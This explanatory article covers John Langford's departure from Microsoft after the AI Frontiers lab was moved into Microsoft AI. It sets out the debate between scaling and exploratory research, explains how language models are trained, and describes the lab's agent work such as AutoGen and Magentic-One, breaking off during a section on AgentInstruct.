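# John Langford's departure from Microsoft and the move of AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI

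## Who is John Langford, and what were AI Frontiers and Microsoft AI?

In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a lab of about 50 people within its research division, into Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own AI models. John Langford, one of the lab's founders, then left the company. In a November 6, 2026 blog post, *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford wrote that the lab was over because the leaders of Microsoft AI believed in building larger models and not in research.

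Since September 14, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page has carried a notice that the lab will pursue the same goals inside Microsoft AI. The disagreement about the lab stems from a technical one about whether a company gains more by enlarging a design that already works or by looking for a better one.

### Langford and the lab

Langford is a machine-learning researcher who worked at Microsoft for 14 years. He earned bachelor's degrees in physics and computer science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, according to his Microsoft Research profile. After that, his CV lists a summer with the learning theorist Michael Kearns at the University of Pennsylvania, a year at IBM, nearly three years at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and six years at Yahoo! Research in New York. In May 2012 he became a founding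 member of Microsoft Research New York.

Engineers probably know Langford best for Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning program that he began at Yahoo!. Its first public version appeared in 2007, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). The program learns from one example at a time. It makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and adjusts itself, so the full dataset never has to fit in memory. A program that learns from text would ordinarily keep a dictionary with a separate slot for every word, and the dictionary would grow with the data. Vowpal Wabbit saves memory by hashing, which uses a fixed formula to assign each word to one of a set number of slots. Two words sometimes land in the same slot, which can slightly reduce accuracy, but memory use stays constant.

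Much of his research concerned learning from interaction, where a program's choices determine what it can learn. For example, a news site that shows a reader one story can record whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether the reader would have clicked on a different one. Langford coined the name "contextual bandit" for this problem. The context is what the site knows about the reader, and "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. In 2010 he, Lihong Li, Wei Chu and Robert Schapire applied the idea to recommending news articles. Langford's personal page also lists work on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and on Isomap, an algorithm that finds simple structure in data with many dimensions.

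Langford was president of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, from 2019 to 2021, and he has written about machine learning on his blog, hunch.net, since at least 2005. In the speaker notes to Daumé and Langford's workshop talk *Vowpal Wabbit*, he described machine learning as a field that "is shifting from an academic discipline to an industrial tool". This background makes him well placed to judge a dispute about research inside a company. He is also a party to the dispute, because he co-wrote the *Full-bandwidth transformer* paper, which he offers as part of his evidence that research is valuable.

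Langford was one of several people who founded AI Frontiers within Microsoft Research in 2023. Ece Kamar, a corporate vice president, directed the lab, which worked mostly on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Langford belonged to a smaller group in New York that wanted to change how models themselves learn and compute. He complained about Microsoft AI from that position, and a colleague who built agents might have found the new division a much easier fit.

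### What the two divisions are for

Microsoft founded Microsoft Research in 1991 as an industrial lab with academic practices. In its statement of purpose, *We advance science and technology to benefit humanity*, the division promises researchers the freedom to work on what they think is most important. It expects them to start from curiosity, look toward long-term benefits and learn from failure. Their work also includes improving Microsoft's products. The division publishes nearly all of its research, and over three decades it has produced tens of thousands of papers and hundreds of open-source projects and datasets. It works through regional labs, whose listed locations include Redmond, New York, Beijing and Bengaluru.

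Microsoft created Microsoft AI much later, in March 2024, to run consumer products such as the Copilot assistant. In November 2025 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, launched a team there to build frontier models, which rank with the most capable in the world (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). Ali Farhadi, who leads the Superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency to Mary Jo Foley for *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). That presumably means building strong models of Microsoft's own and relying less on outside suppliers such as OpenAI.

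In June 2026 the division announced seven models for images, voice, transcription, coding and reasoning. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) presents them as one family that plugs into products people already use. The coding model, for instance, works inside GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Suleyman's "hill-climbing machine" is the organization itself, which is meant to improve with each cycle as it applies more computing power, better data and sharper evaluation.

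In practice, a research lab and a division that must ship models differ in what they count as finished work. Lab researchers can publish a careful experiment even if it shows an idea failing. A division that ships models has to give other teams something that works, by a certain date and at a cost per request that the product can bear. Suleyman wants small teams with testable goals "over short time periods". An idea that needs three years and has a one-in-ten chance of working may be an excellent bet for a lab, but it is close to useless for a team with a launch in the spring.

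The two divisions reward different things, but their work overlaps more than that suggests. AI Frontiers released models and software that outsiders could use, and Microsoft AI publishes technical reports on its models.

### How a language model works

Given the unfinished sentence "The ferry is late because of", a language model first cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. This example has six tokens, one per word, but a rarer word such as "ferrymaster" might become two or three. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, which in a large model is several thousand numbers long.

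These lists pass through a transformer, the neural network design that most language models use. A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer first mixes information from earlier tokens into the list at every token, an operation called attention. At "of", the model can draw on "ferry" and "late", so the numbers there come to represent something like a delay on the water. The layer then transforms each list separately and passes it to the next layer. The list at a given token, at any stage, is the model's hidden state at that token.

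After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at "of" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Perhaps "fog" gets 25%, "ice" 10% and "marmalade" almost nothing. The model picks one, say "fog", adds it to the sentence and repeats the process for the next token.

Only the chosen token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, which matters a good deal for the New York group's work. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is 16.6), while the final hidden state used to pick it contains thousands of numbers. Each layer can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but no layer receives that final hidden state as input. The model therefore has to recompute anything it computed only at the very top of the stack, or continue without it.

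The model's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that control how each layer transforms its input. They start out random, and pretraining gives them useful values. In this first and largest stage of training, the model reads an enormous body of text and tries to predict each next token. Suppose the real sentence continued with "fog". The standard measure of error is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token).

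At 25% the loss is 1.39. Had the model given "fog" 30%, the loss would have been 1.20, and a model certain of the right answer would score zero. The training software works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. An optimizer then uses those slopes to adjust the parameters. The simplest optimizer follows the rule

new value = old value − step size × slope,

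so a parameter whose increase would raise the loss goes down a little. In practice the software averages over a large batch of text before each adjustment, and then does it again, many thousands of times. More refined optimizers choose better adjustments and so reach the same loss in fewer steps, which is why a lab short of computing power might care about them.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and software around it can make it an agent. If a user asks an agent to move a booking to a later ferry, the model writes a command to open the timetable. The surrounding program runs the command and adds the timetable to the model's input as tokens, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the booking is changed or the attempt fails. Each step is still next-token prediction, but later steps depend on earlier ones,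 so an early mistake about the date can make the rest wrong.

### Scaling and exploratory research

There are two broad ways to improve a model. Scaling means using more parameters, data and computing power while keeping the same basic design. In the ferry example, the same kind of transformer would have more layers or longer lists of numbers, and would be trained on more text. Exploratory research means trying new designs or training methods whose benefits are uncertain, such as a transformer that passes more than one token's worth of information from each step to the next.

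A great advantage of scaling is that companies can forecast its results. Engineers train a series of small models, plot the loss against the computing power, and extend the curve to estimate how a much larger model will do. The forecast can be wrong, and a lower loss does not reliably make a product more useful. Still, a manager can use the curve to help justify a very large purchase of chips, whereas an untried idea has no such curve.

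A field risks settling on a design too early. *Headroom for AI development*, a hunch.net post that Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb helped to create, gives the example of speech recognition, where researchers spent decades refining hidden Markov models, a statistical method for modeling sequences, before deep learning overtook them. Suleyman's hill-climbing metaphor has the same weakness. A hill-climbing algorithm keeps taking whatever nearby step improves its score, so it can end up on top of a small hill and miss a much higher one. History is not conclusive, though, because deep learning's victories are easier to remember than the many novel designs that went nowhere.

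A company has a fixed number of chips at any moment, and a chip training an experimental model cannot also train a product model or answer customers' requests. Langford recalls that computing power was often a severe bottleneck at AI Frontiers.

Some rough arithmetic shows where the conflict bites. By a common rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The largest experiments in the *Full-bandwidth transformer* paper, as EconoTimes describes them, used models with one billion parameters and 400 billion tokens of text. For a standard transformer of that size, the cost is

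6 × 10⁹ × (4 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations.

A product model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would need 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 750 times as many as the small model. Each exploratory test at the small size needs at least two runs, one with the new design and one with a standard design for comparison, and most ideas will need several attempts before they work at all. Even so, a company could run dozens of these tests with a tenth of the compute the product model needs.

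Research becomes expensive when a small test succeeds. An improvement that shows up at one billion parameters may shrink or disappear in a larger model, and the only sure way to find out is to train the larger model. The researchers will want a run at five billion parameters and eventually one at 30 billion, which uses as much computing power as the product model itself. If the idea holds up, every later model could be cheaper or better, but if it fails, the company could have used the same chips to train a bigger version of a design it already trusted.

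## What did Langford say when he left?

Langford believes that Microsoft AI settled this contest over chips by giving up on research. In his November 6 blog post, he explained why he could not work in the division and why he did not return to Microsoft Research. On X, he called the events a hard and painful experience, according to Rana Amin (2026) in the Egyptian newspaper *Youm7*. (Amin paraphrased him in Arabic, so his own words may have differed somewhat.) The blog post is calmer, and in it he concedes a good deal to the other side.

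### The complaint about Microsoft AI

Langford began by granting that the merger could have made sense, since two groups building AI models inside one company can concentrate their efforts by joining. He wrote that AI Frontiers was ahead of Microsoft AI in some areas and behind it in others, and that Microsoft AI was much larger.

Langford thought the merger went wrong because the two groups had incompatible ideas about how to make better models. He blamed the "ex-Inflection leadership" of Microsoft AI, whose core philosophy he described as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Inflection AI was a startup that Suleyman co-founded in 2022 and ran until 2024, when he and much of its staff joined Microsoft.

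The "ex-Inflection" label does not fit everyone in charge. Ali Farhadi, who heads the Superintelligence team, came from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute he used to run. Given that career, he is not obviously hostile to research, though he may well manage a team differently when it has products to ship. Langford may have meant only Suleyman and the people who arrived with him.

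He saw reasons for the leaders' preference. There is plenty of evidence, he wrote, that bigger models make better predictions, and a business can forecast the returns to scale far more reliably than the returns to research. A division that follows this logic puts most of its effort into getting, making and refining data. That work was quite different from what the New York group knew and cared about.

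Whether Langford's description is accurate depends on what counts as research. Choosing training data takes experiments. A team might train two small models on two versions of a dataset, see which does better, and repeat this for months. Many people in the field would call that research. Langford evidently means something narrower, close to what the previous section called exploratory research. In that sense, his description could be accurate even if many people at Microsoft AI consider themselves researchers.

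He also had little time to observe the division, since he joined in early September and had left by November 6, at most about nine weeks later. He reports from direct experience that he could not get innovations into use, "or even seriously considered". The failure to get anything into use is weak evidence, because nine weeks is too short to build a new design into a large model. The lack of serious consideration is more telling, because hearing out a proposal takes only an afternoon. Still, leaders might dismiss a proposal because they reject research in general, think the particular idea is weak, or have already committed their chips and staff to the next model. Langford settled on the first explanation, perhaps with good reason, but his post doesn't rule out the other two.

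Suleyman's own words fit Langford's account but don't settle the matter. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses*, he told employees in an email that his goal required frontier models "at scale" and that "everything else follows from this". He added that the long-term plan for computing power was now locked. However, Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026) includes praise for Suleyman's commitment to "advancing the frontiers of model science". An email about priorities is probably better evidence than a compliment in an announcement, but neither shows how many people or chips the division set aside for untested designs.

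Langford added that there was "plenty of evidence that they just did not really want us", but gave no examples. He could easily be right, even if no one was hostile to research. Senior executives can order a merger that the receiving division did not request, and a team with a settled plan may see 50 newcomers mainly as people it has to find work for. It is unclear whether "us" means the whole lab or mainly the New York group.

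### Why he thinks a scaling-only focus is a mistake

Langford called the scaling-only focus "both misdirected and not fun". The first complaint is a judgment about what is good for Microsoft, and the second is about his own tastes. He thinks that people who have to balance two competing ideals, such as innovation and size, often tire of it and adopt one completely, and that they choose scaling because it is more straightforward. He argued that research is worthwhile, citing a design related to his own group's work that might greatly reduce the cost of training and running models.

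Langford argues against doing *only* scaling, which is easier to defend than a claim that research beats scaling. He just has to show that the best share for research is more than zero. Suppose a training run would take 100 days on all of a division's chips. Reserving 5% of the chips for research would stretch the run to about 105 days. Leaders who refuse even that must think the research is unlikely to be worth a five-day delay, which is hard to defend over several generations of models.

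Trying new designs takes engineers' time as well as chips. They have to adapt the training software to each design, and when a run goes badly, they have to work out whether the design or the software is at fault. The people who can do this are often the ones most needed for the next product model, so a manager could reasonably decide that their time is scarcer than computing power.

The weaker step is the claim that Microsoft AI pursued only scaling. Within a few sentences, Langford went from calling scaling the leaders' core philosophy to describing a "scaling-only environment", but a core philosophy can leave room for other things. If the division was already using 5% of its computing power for new designs, the argument above would not apply to it. Langford might still want 20%, but he would need a different argument, one that compares how much an additional chip would contribute to scaling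 and to new designs.

Langford had written about this before the merger. In *Headroom for AI development*, he estimated that a child takes in roughly one token of language per second, averaged over the whole day, including sleep and silence. At that rate, a person needs about 31 years to reach a billion tokens. Microsoft's Phi family of small language models was partly an attempt to learn more from better-chosen text, yet the latest had trained on 10 trillion tokens, 10,000 times as many. Langford could not entirely rule out that better data would close the gap, but he found the idea unconvincing. He thought the gap was a sign that much better ways of learning must exist.

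The comparison is imperfect because a language model learns much that most children don't, including tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of human languages. Children also learn by seeing and touching things, but Langford still found about a tenfold gap when he generously counted that experience as tokens. Even if the estimate is off, it helps explain why he would see a division devoted mainly to data as heading the wrong way.

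In the same essay he accepted that simply gathering more data "may indeed be valid in some cases" as a business choice. He made exceptions for data that is hard to collect, such as demonstrations for robots or the habits of an individual user. His argument therefore predates any quarrel with his new managers. But he arrived at Microsoft AI with firm opinions, and may have been quick to see a rejection of research in what someone else would have called a tight schedule.

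### Why he did not go back to Microsoft Research

The obvious alternative was to return to the research division, where Langford had spent most of his 14 years at the company. After talking with people there, he had two objections.

The first was that his research would have no path to real use. He reasoned that if he could not get new ideas considered inside Microsoft AI, his chances of doing so from Microsoft Research would be quite small.

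This follows fairly well for his kind of work. A new design for a language model is useful only to someone who trains language models, and Microsoft AI trains the ones for Microsoft's products. A researcher elsewhere in the company would have to persuade the same leaders from outside their organization. The objection would be weaker for someone who builds software for agents, because a lab can release a tool as open source and outsiders can adopt it without permission. Langford released Vowpal Wabbit this way. He and his colleagues also published papers on their model designs, so other companies could try them, but he was not comfortable working for a company that would not use them.

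His second objection concerned what he called the "basic deal" at Microsoft Research: do good work and good things happen. As far as he could tell, his lab had done good work, and Microsoft had moved it without its consent. He wrote that he would not be surprised to see this happen to other groups until the leaders of Microsoft Research develop the will to organize effectively. He was criticizing his old division as well as his new one, and he seems to think that better-organized leaders could have kept the lab.

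One transfer is weak evidence that the deal has broken down. Langford would know whether anyone asked for his agreement, but the quality of the lab's work is his own assessment, and people could disagree about what the move meant. An executive might sincerely have seen it as a reward, since it put the lab next to the company's model builders and, in principle, closer to users. Microsoft's notice presents the move as a continuation of the lab's work. Part of the problem for Langford was what he found once he was at Microsoft AI.

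Still, Langford's point would hold even if every transfer were well meant. Researchers often choose places like Microsoft Research over better-paid work because they can pick their own problems there. If they believe a successful group may lose that freedom at short notice, the job becomes less attractive and some will leave before it happens. But Langford expressed only his own fear, which does not show whether many researchers at Microsoft share it.

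### What he left out

In his post, Langford did not name any leader of Microsoft AI, describe a proposal that the division turned down, or say what reasons anyone gave him. He also did not say who decided to move the lab, or how much computing power his group had before and after the move. An example of a rejected proposal, with the reason for the rejection, would have been more informative to an outsider than the phrase "aggressively not research".

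He may have had good reasons for not saying more. Departing employees usually have a duty of confidentiality, and he wrote that he had "situated my folks" as best he could before leaving. If some of them still worked for the leaders he was criticizing, a more detailed post could have made their lives harder.

Langford did not name his next employer, and neither did EconoTimes in its report nine days later. He wrote that he was fortunate because many other people in the world can see the value of research and innovation, and that every other founding leader of the lab seemed to have reached a similar conclusion. These remarks suggest he had options. He also wrote that Microsoft could become attractive for research again if the people in control developed "a little bit more wisdom".

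### Reactions

EconoTimes reported Langford's post alongside Microsoft's notice about the lab and included no comment from the company on his criticisms. It also noted that when Langford wrote that AI Frontiers was "over", he did not specify whether he meant the original group he had helped to organize or the whole lab. At the end of the post, he told prospective interns that there would be no internships with "the folks there" in the coming year and sent his best wishes to the people he was leaving behind, so he plainly knew that some of the staff remained. He most likely meant that the lab as he and the other founders had conceived it was finished, which Microsoft's notice does not contradict.

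Andrew O'Shei, a developer who teaches mobile programming at Université Paris 8, was largely sympathetic. In *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, O'Shei (2026) called scaling an understandable commercial decision, since a company that has spent billions on computing clusters will feel safer with methods it knows. But he thought neglecting design creates an "expensive blind spot", because a company pays for an inefficient model every time someone uses it. He also expected companies that rely only on scale to be vulnerable once additional computing power starts bringing smaller gains.

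His point about running costs is a good one if a better design exists and still works at full size. O'Shei largely assumed both. Langford had written that a related design might match a model twice its size, but in O'Shei's retelling such designs can halve the computing requirements. O'Shei also wrote that Microsoft had dissolved the group, although Microsoft says the lab's work continues. O'Shei added that the new priorities had displaced agent software such as AutoGen, a tool for coordinating several agents, but Langford did not claim this.

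O'Shei's account agrees with Langford's post but does not corroborate it, because O'Shei drew on the post. Neither O'Shei nor EconoTimes quoted a former colleague or anyone at Microsoft AI, so Langford is the only firsthand source in either article for what happened inside the division that autumn.

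## Why was AI Frontiers founded, and how was it run?

Langford's complaint that Microsoft Research doesn't organize effectively predates his quarrel with Microsoft AI. In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, he concluded that research needed more organization than was usual in the division. Other groups were putting so much support and focus behind their work that he thought one person's clever idea was "likely to arrive late and unconvincing", because one person could not move fast enough or build strong enough baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat.

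Some arithmetic shows how much speed depends on resources. The billion-parameter training run in the first section takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. If a modern AI chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a researcher with one eight-chip machine waits

2.4 × 10²¹ ÷ (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 750,000 seconds,

or nearly nine days. A group with 128 chips gets the same answer in about 13 hours. When a run fails because of a bug, which happens often with new designs, the group loses a night and the lone researcher loses more than a week.

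### What a convincing baseline takes

A researcher who invents a new way to pretrain a model has to compare it with a standard transformer, but has probably spent months tuning the new method and perhaps an afternoon tuning the standard one. Results depend heavily on settings such as the optimizer's step size, and the best settings differ between designs, so a fair test has to tune both. Trying five step sizes on each design takes ten runs, and doing that at three model sizes, to see whether the advantage shrinks as models grow, takes 30. A skeptic will also want some runs repeated with different random starting parameters, in case the difference was luck.

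The NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, shows how much careful tuning can improve a baseline. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records. Over one stretch, 29 changes cut the time from 214.2 seconds to 132.2. The biggest saved 7.6%, and most saved less than 2%. Just updating PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, saved 2.4%.

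A new design that trains in 180 seconds would look like a 16% improvement over the 214-second baseline, but it would be 36% slower than the 132-second one. Many of the 29 changes might speed up the new design too, but the inventor would have to do the extra work of adding them to find out.

Brunborg's record is a partial counterexample to Langford's argument, because it suggests that one person with a clever idea can still get a striking result. Apparently working alone, Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on short sequences of tokens. But Brunborg started from a baseline that other people had built and published, and each run took less than a minute. Pretraining a billion-parameter model takes much longer, and a researcher may have no good baseline unless an organization provides one.

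Training the baseline can take more compute than training the new model. According to EconoTimes, the models in *Full-bandwidth transformer* were trained on up to 400 billion tokens and did as well, or nearly as well, as standard transformers trained on about 50% more. To show this, the researchers had to train the standard models on the extra tokens. At the largest size that would mean 600 billion tokens, or 13 days on the eight-chip machine.

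### The founders and the mission

Several colleagues agreed with Langford, and they set up AI Frontiers in October 2023. His post mentioned a founding leadership team but did not name its other members. Ece Kamar was very probably one of them. Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents*, an interview from late 2024, introduces her as managing director and credits "her lab" with developing AutoGen, its software for coordinating agents, in late 2023, within about three months of the founding. Her 2010 doctorate was on multi-agent systems and collaboration between people and AI, so the lab's later direction suited her.

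Rafah Hosn, the group product manager, was another senior figure. She had only recently taken that job when she appeared on the Microsoft Research podcast *Ideas*, so she may have joined after AI Frontiers was founded.

Microsoft Research's *Mission of AI Frontiers*, which was online by July 2024, gave the lab's goal as expanding "the pareto frontier of AI capabilities, efficiency, and safety". A Pareto frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, where gaining in one respect means losing in another. Expanding it could mean making a model cheaper to run without making it less capable or less safe. The lab planned to do this partly by rethinking "current architectures and learning signals", which fairly describes Langford's interests. Its three areas of work were foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), platforms for agents that learn, and evaluation.

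By April 2026, foundation models no longer had their own heading, and all three research areas were about agents: helping them adapt during long tasks, making them reliable, and redesigning work so that people and agents can collaborate. Microsoft Research now wrote that generative AI would fulfill its promise only when people looked at the world "through an agent-native lens".

The page still listed small language models and model optimization among the lab's achievements, and the New York group released papers on model design as late as August 2026, so that work had continued. But Langford's subject was already peripheral to the lab's stated mission months before the move to Microsoft AI. He did not mention this in his post, and if it bothered him, it evidently did so much less than what came afterwards.

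Kamar told Tech Brew that her organization saw foundation models "only as a component of the larger system". She thought several agents working together could get around some of the transformer's limitations, whereas Langford's group wanted to redesign the transformer itself. She did not reject scaling, and said she had no data on whether its returns would diminish.

### How the lab chose its work

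Hosn described the research as a stack with three layers. At the bottom, researchers looked for new model designs and chose the pretraining data. In the middle, they trained existing models, especially small ones, further for particular skills. At the top, they combined models into agents that could handle complex tasks and, ideally, learn as they worked. Evaluation and safety work covered all three layers. Langford's New York group worked mainly on the bottom layer.

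A lab of about 50 people could not cover this range of work if everyone pursued a separate project, as researchers at Microsoft Research traditionally could. But if the director chose every project, the lab would miss ideas that only the people closest to a problem could see. Langford wrote that decisions came from neither the top nor the bottom but "mostly somewhere in the messy middle". Microsoft's page describes a similar compromise, combining freedom to pursue ideas with "focused, collaborative execution". Langford admitted that disagreements were sometimes quite hard to resolve, but he did not explain how the lab settled them.

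The shortage of computing power must have made those disagreements worse, because someone who needs 128 chips for a week has to persuade colleagues, while a theorist can carry on with an idea they dislike. The shortage may also have helped push the lab towards agents. Agent research would have used scarce chips efficiently, since a team can build an agent around a model that another company has already trained, and Kamar told Tech Brew that small specialized models are enough for an agent with a well-defined job. Neither she nor Langford gave this as a reason for the change.

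The lab also worked to short deadlines. On the podcast, Hosn said researchers used to be able to test something for three months and then spend a year turning it into a product, but now other people would overtake them within three months. Researchers who once thought six years ahead now had to think about the next three months, she said. She wanted them to work with product teams on problems a few months away, though not on features that could ship immediately.

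This makes the lab's habits look closer to those of Suleyman's teams at Microsoft AI. The lab differed more clearly in its attitude to failure. Hosn expected it to make bets that would be hard to make elsewhere in the company, and said research was a place where "failing is totally fine". She was speaking as a product manager and admitted a bias towards practical uses. Three months may have felt short to someone designing models, although it is enough time for about ten consecutive runs at a billion parameters each on the eight-chip machine.

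### Shared code and the four pipelines

AI Frontiers kept its code in a monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects, and by default shared it with all of Microsoft Research. The repository included code for pretraining models at "edge scale", which generally means small enough to run on a device such as a phone or laptop. Langford described this code as already proven. A researcher in another lab with an idea about attention could, in principle, copy a working setup, change one part and compare the results, which is roughly the advantage Brunborg had.

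The code that adjusts a model's parameters is a small part of what it takes to build one. A full pipeline usually starts with programs that gather text, remove junk and duplicates, split the text into tokens and mix the sources in chosen proportions. The training software then spreads the work over many chips, combines their results after each batch, and saves its progress so that one broken chip does not ruin the run. Further programs test the finished model, train it to follow instructions and convert it into a form that needs less computing power to run. Mistakes can be hard to notice. If some test questions slip into the training text, nothing crashes, and the model appears better than it is.

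Langford knew of at least four efforts to develop such pipelines. One was his own lab's, and the other three did not share their code across Microsoft Research. He called the work substantial but gave no figure. If each pipeline took five engineers one year, the four would take 20 engineer-years, up to 15 of them spent repeating work. AI Frontiers had about 50 people in total.

Duplication also makes research results harder to trust. If two teams use different pipelines and one gets a better model, the cause could be its new design, its cleaner data or a newer version of PyTorch. When one team finds a bug, it fixes its own code, and the other three may never hear about it.

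Some of the duplication was probably justified. Code for models small enough to run on a phone may not work well on thousands of chips, and a team preparing a product can have legal or security reasons for keeping its data private. But four pipelines is a lot, and one of the better arguments for merging AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI is that a single division can agree on one.

In October 2026, about a month after the move, Langford presented the pretraining code in a keynote called "Research at AI Speed" at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in San Francisco. COLM (2026) scheduled the main conference for October 6 to 8. According to Klinger (2026), in *Conference Report*, the organizers sold all 3,000 places and ran one session at a time, so no other talk overlapped with his.

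The title fits the concern that led him to help found the lab. For Langford, organizing research seems to mean getting people to work together on fewer things and giving them tested code so they can quickly find out whether an idea works. This approach could take a lab of 50 people quite far with billion-parameter models, but it would help much less with a trial at the size of a product model, which needs many more chips. Microsoft AI was the obvious place inside Microsoft to look for them.

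## What did AI Frontiers build?

AI Frontiers could do most of its work without chips on that scale because its best-known systems ran on models that other teams had trained. Its researchers wrote software that let several agents share a task. They also had agents generate training data, then used it to teach small models to do jobs that had needed large ones. Langford complained about having no path for getting research used, so it matters how much of this work reached Microsoft's customers.

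### AutoGen

AutoGen is an open-source library for writing programs in which several agents exchange messages. It is a little older than Tech Brew's account of its origins suggests. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) described it in *AutoGen* in August 2023, two months before AI Frontiers existed. Some of them worked at Pennsylvania State University and other universities. Three of the Microsoft authors, Gagan Bansal, Erkang Zhu and Ahmed Awadallah, later published under the lab's name, so the lab probably inherited the project along with its people.

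An AutoGen agent is anything that can receive a message and reply to it, including a language model, a tool or a person. For example, if a user asks how many prime numbers are below 10,000, an assistant agent, which is a language model, writes a short program and sends it to a second agent, which runs it and sends back the output. If the program crashes, the second agent sends back the error message and the assistant tries again. Once the assistant receives the answer, 1,229, it sends the word "TERMINATE" and the exchange stops. Each agent has a reply function that runs whenever a message arrives, so the conversation proceeds without a central program directing it.

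In AutoGen, a group chat manager runs conversations among more than two agents. It uses a language model to pick the next speaker, collects that agent's message and sends it to the other agents.

It isn't obvious why this should help, since the agents are often the same model with different instructions. Wu and colleagues tested the idea on an assistant that answers supply-chain questions by writing code. In one version, a single agent wrote the code and checked that it was safe to run. In the other, a separate agent did the checking. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, the separate checker improved the F1 score for detecting unsafe code by 35% with GPT-3.5 but only 8% with GPT-4. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe programs the system caught with how often the programs it flagged were unsafe. If weaker models generally gain more from dividing the work, better models should make elaborate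 teams of agents less necessary.

In late 2024, Kamar told Tech Brew that OpenAI's o1 model could already do some reasoning by itself that had previously taken several agents. She still expected organizations to use teams of agents, because they were creating separate agents for different kinds of expertise.

AutoGen became very popular. Two years after its release, it had 559 contributors and 50,400 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub, according to Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*. But by then Microsoft had two overlapping toolkits for building agents, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. In October 2025 it released a preview of a single successor, Agent Framework, and stopped adding features to the older two. Microsoft promised to keep providing bug fixes and security patches for them, VentureBeat reported. AutoGen is now "community managed going forward", according to its README file. O'Shei blamed Microsoft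 AI's priorities for displacing AutoGen, but Microsoft retired it about 11 months before the lab joined Microsoft AI.

### Magentic-One

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built *Magentic-One* on AutoGen and released it in November 2024. In a plain group chat, no agent is responsible for keeping a plan, so they added a lead agent, the Orchestrator. It directs four others: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them.

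The Orchestrator keeps two written records. Its task ledger holds known facts, facts it still needs, educated guesses and a plan. Its progress ledger covers the current step. Before each step, the Orchestrator answers five questions: whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. A counter goes up whenever the team is looping or stuck. When the count passes two, the Orchestrator stops, works out what went wrong, rewrites the task ledger and starts again with a new plan.

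One of the test questions is which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. In a hypothetical run of Magentic-One, the Orchestrator notes that it needs a list of birthplaces and their coordinates, and guesses that Honolulu, where Barack Obama was born, is the westernmost. It plans for WebSurfer to find the data and Coder to compare the longitudes. WebSurfer finds a list of birthplaces, but the map site it uses to look up each city keeps failing to load. After the third check with no progress, the counter passes its limit. The Orchestrator writes a new plan in which WebSurfer looks for one table with all the coordinates, and every agent clears its conversation history before starting on it. WebSurfer finds a table, Coder writes a program to sort the cities, and ComputerTerminal runs it. The westernmost city is Honolulu, at about 158 degrees west, and the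 easternmost, at 71 degrees, is the Massachusetts town where John Adams and John Quincy Adams were born.

The team could still find the right place but fail by giving the wrong name. John Adams and John Quincy Adams were both born in a part of Braintree that is now in Quincy, and the benchmark checks answers by matching text.

That benchmark, GAIA, contains questions that need several steps and tools. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview models, Magentic-One answered 38% correctly, compared with 92% for people and less than 7% for GPT-4 alone. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, Magentic-One completed 32.8% using only GPT-4o, compared with 57.1% for the best system of the time and 78% for people. Fourney and colleagues had debugged their setup on about half of the WebArena tasks, and they reported that it completed 35.1% of those and 30.5% of the rest.

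They also tested which parts of the system mattered. Replacing the Orchestrator with AutoGen's simple group chat cut performance on GAIA by 31%, and removing any of the other agents cut it by 21% to 39%. The 31% drop is good evidence that the ledgers help. The other drops are weaker evidence for teamwork than they seem, because removing FileSurfer also removes the tool for opening files. A single agent with all the same tools might have done as well.

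The lab later built something close to that. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced a system descended from Magentic-One with one agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, rose from 67% to 83%. The underlying model also changed, so the comparison cannot show that one agent is better than several. But it shows that Magentic-One's 2024 scores are out of date and that, with a strong enough model, the lab no longer needed the team of agents.

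### AgentInstruct and the Phi models

Agents can also write training examples for other models. In *AgentInstruct*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2024) used groups of agents to turn ordinary documents into 25 million exercises with answers, covering 17 skills.

One exercise began as a web article about uric acid. An agent rewrote it as a short argument that high uric acid may increase the risk of heart disease. Another agent, which could choose from 43 types of reading question, wrote a multiple-choice question asking which of five statements would most strengthen the argument. Then a "suggester" agent proposed ways to make the question harder, such as adding an option that looks relevant but isn't, and an "editor" agent made the changes. Because each exercise starts from a different document, the results are more varied than if someone had simply asked a model for 25 million questions.

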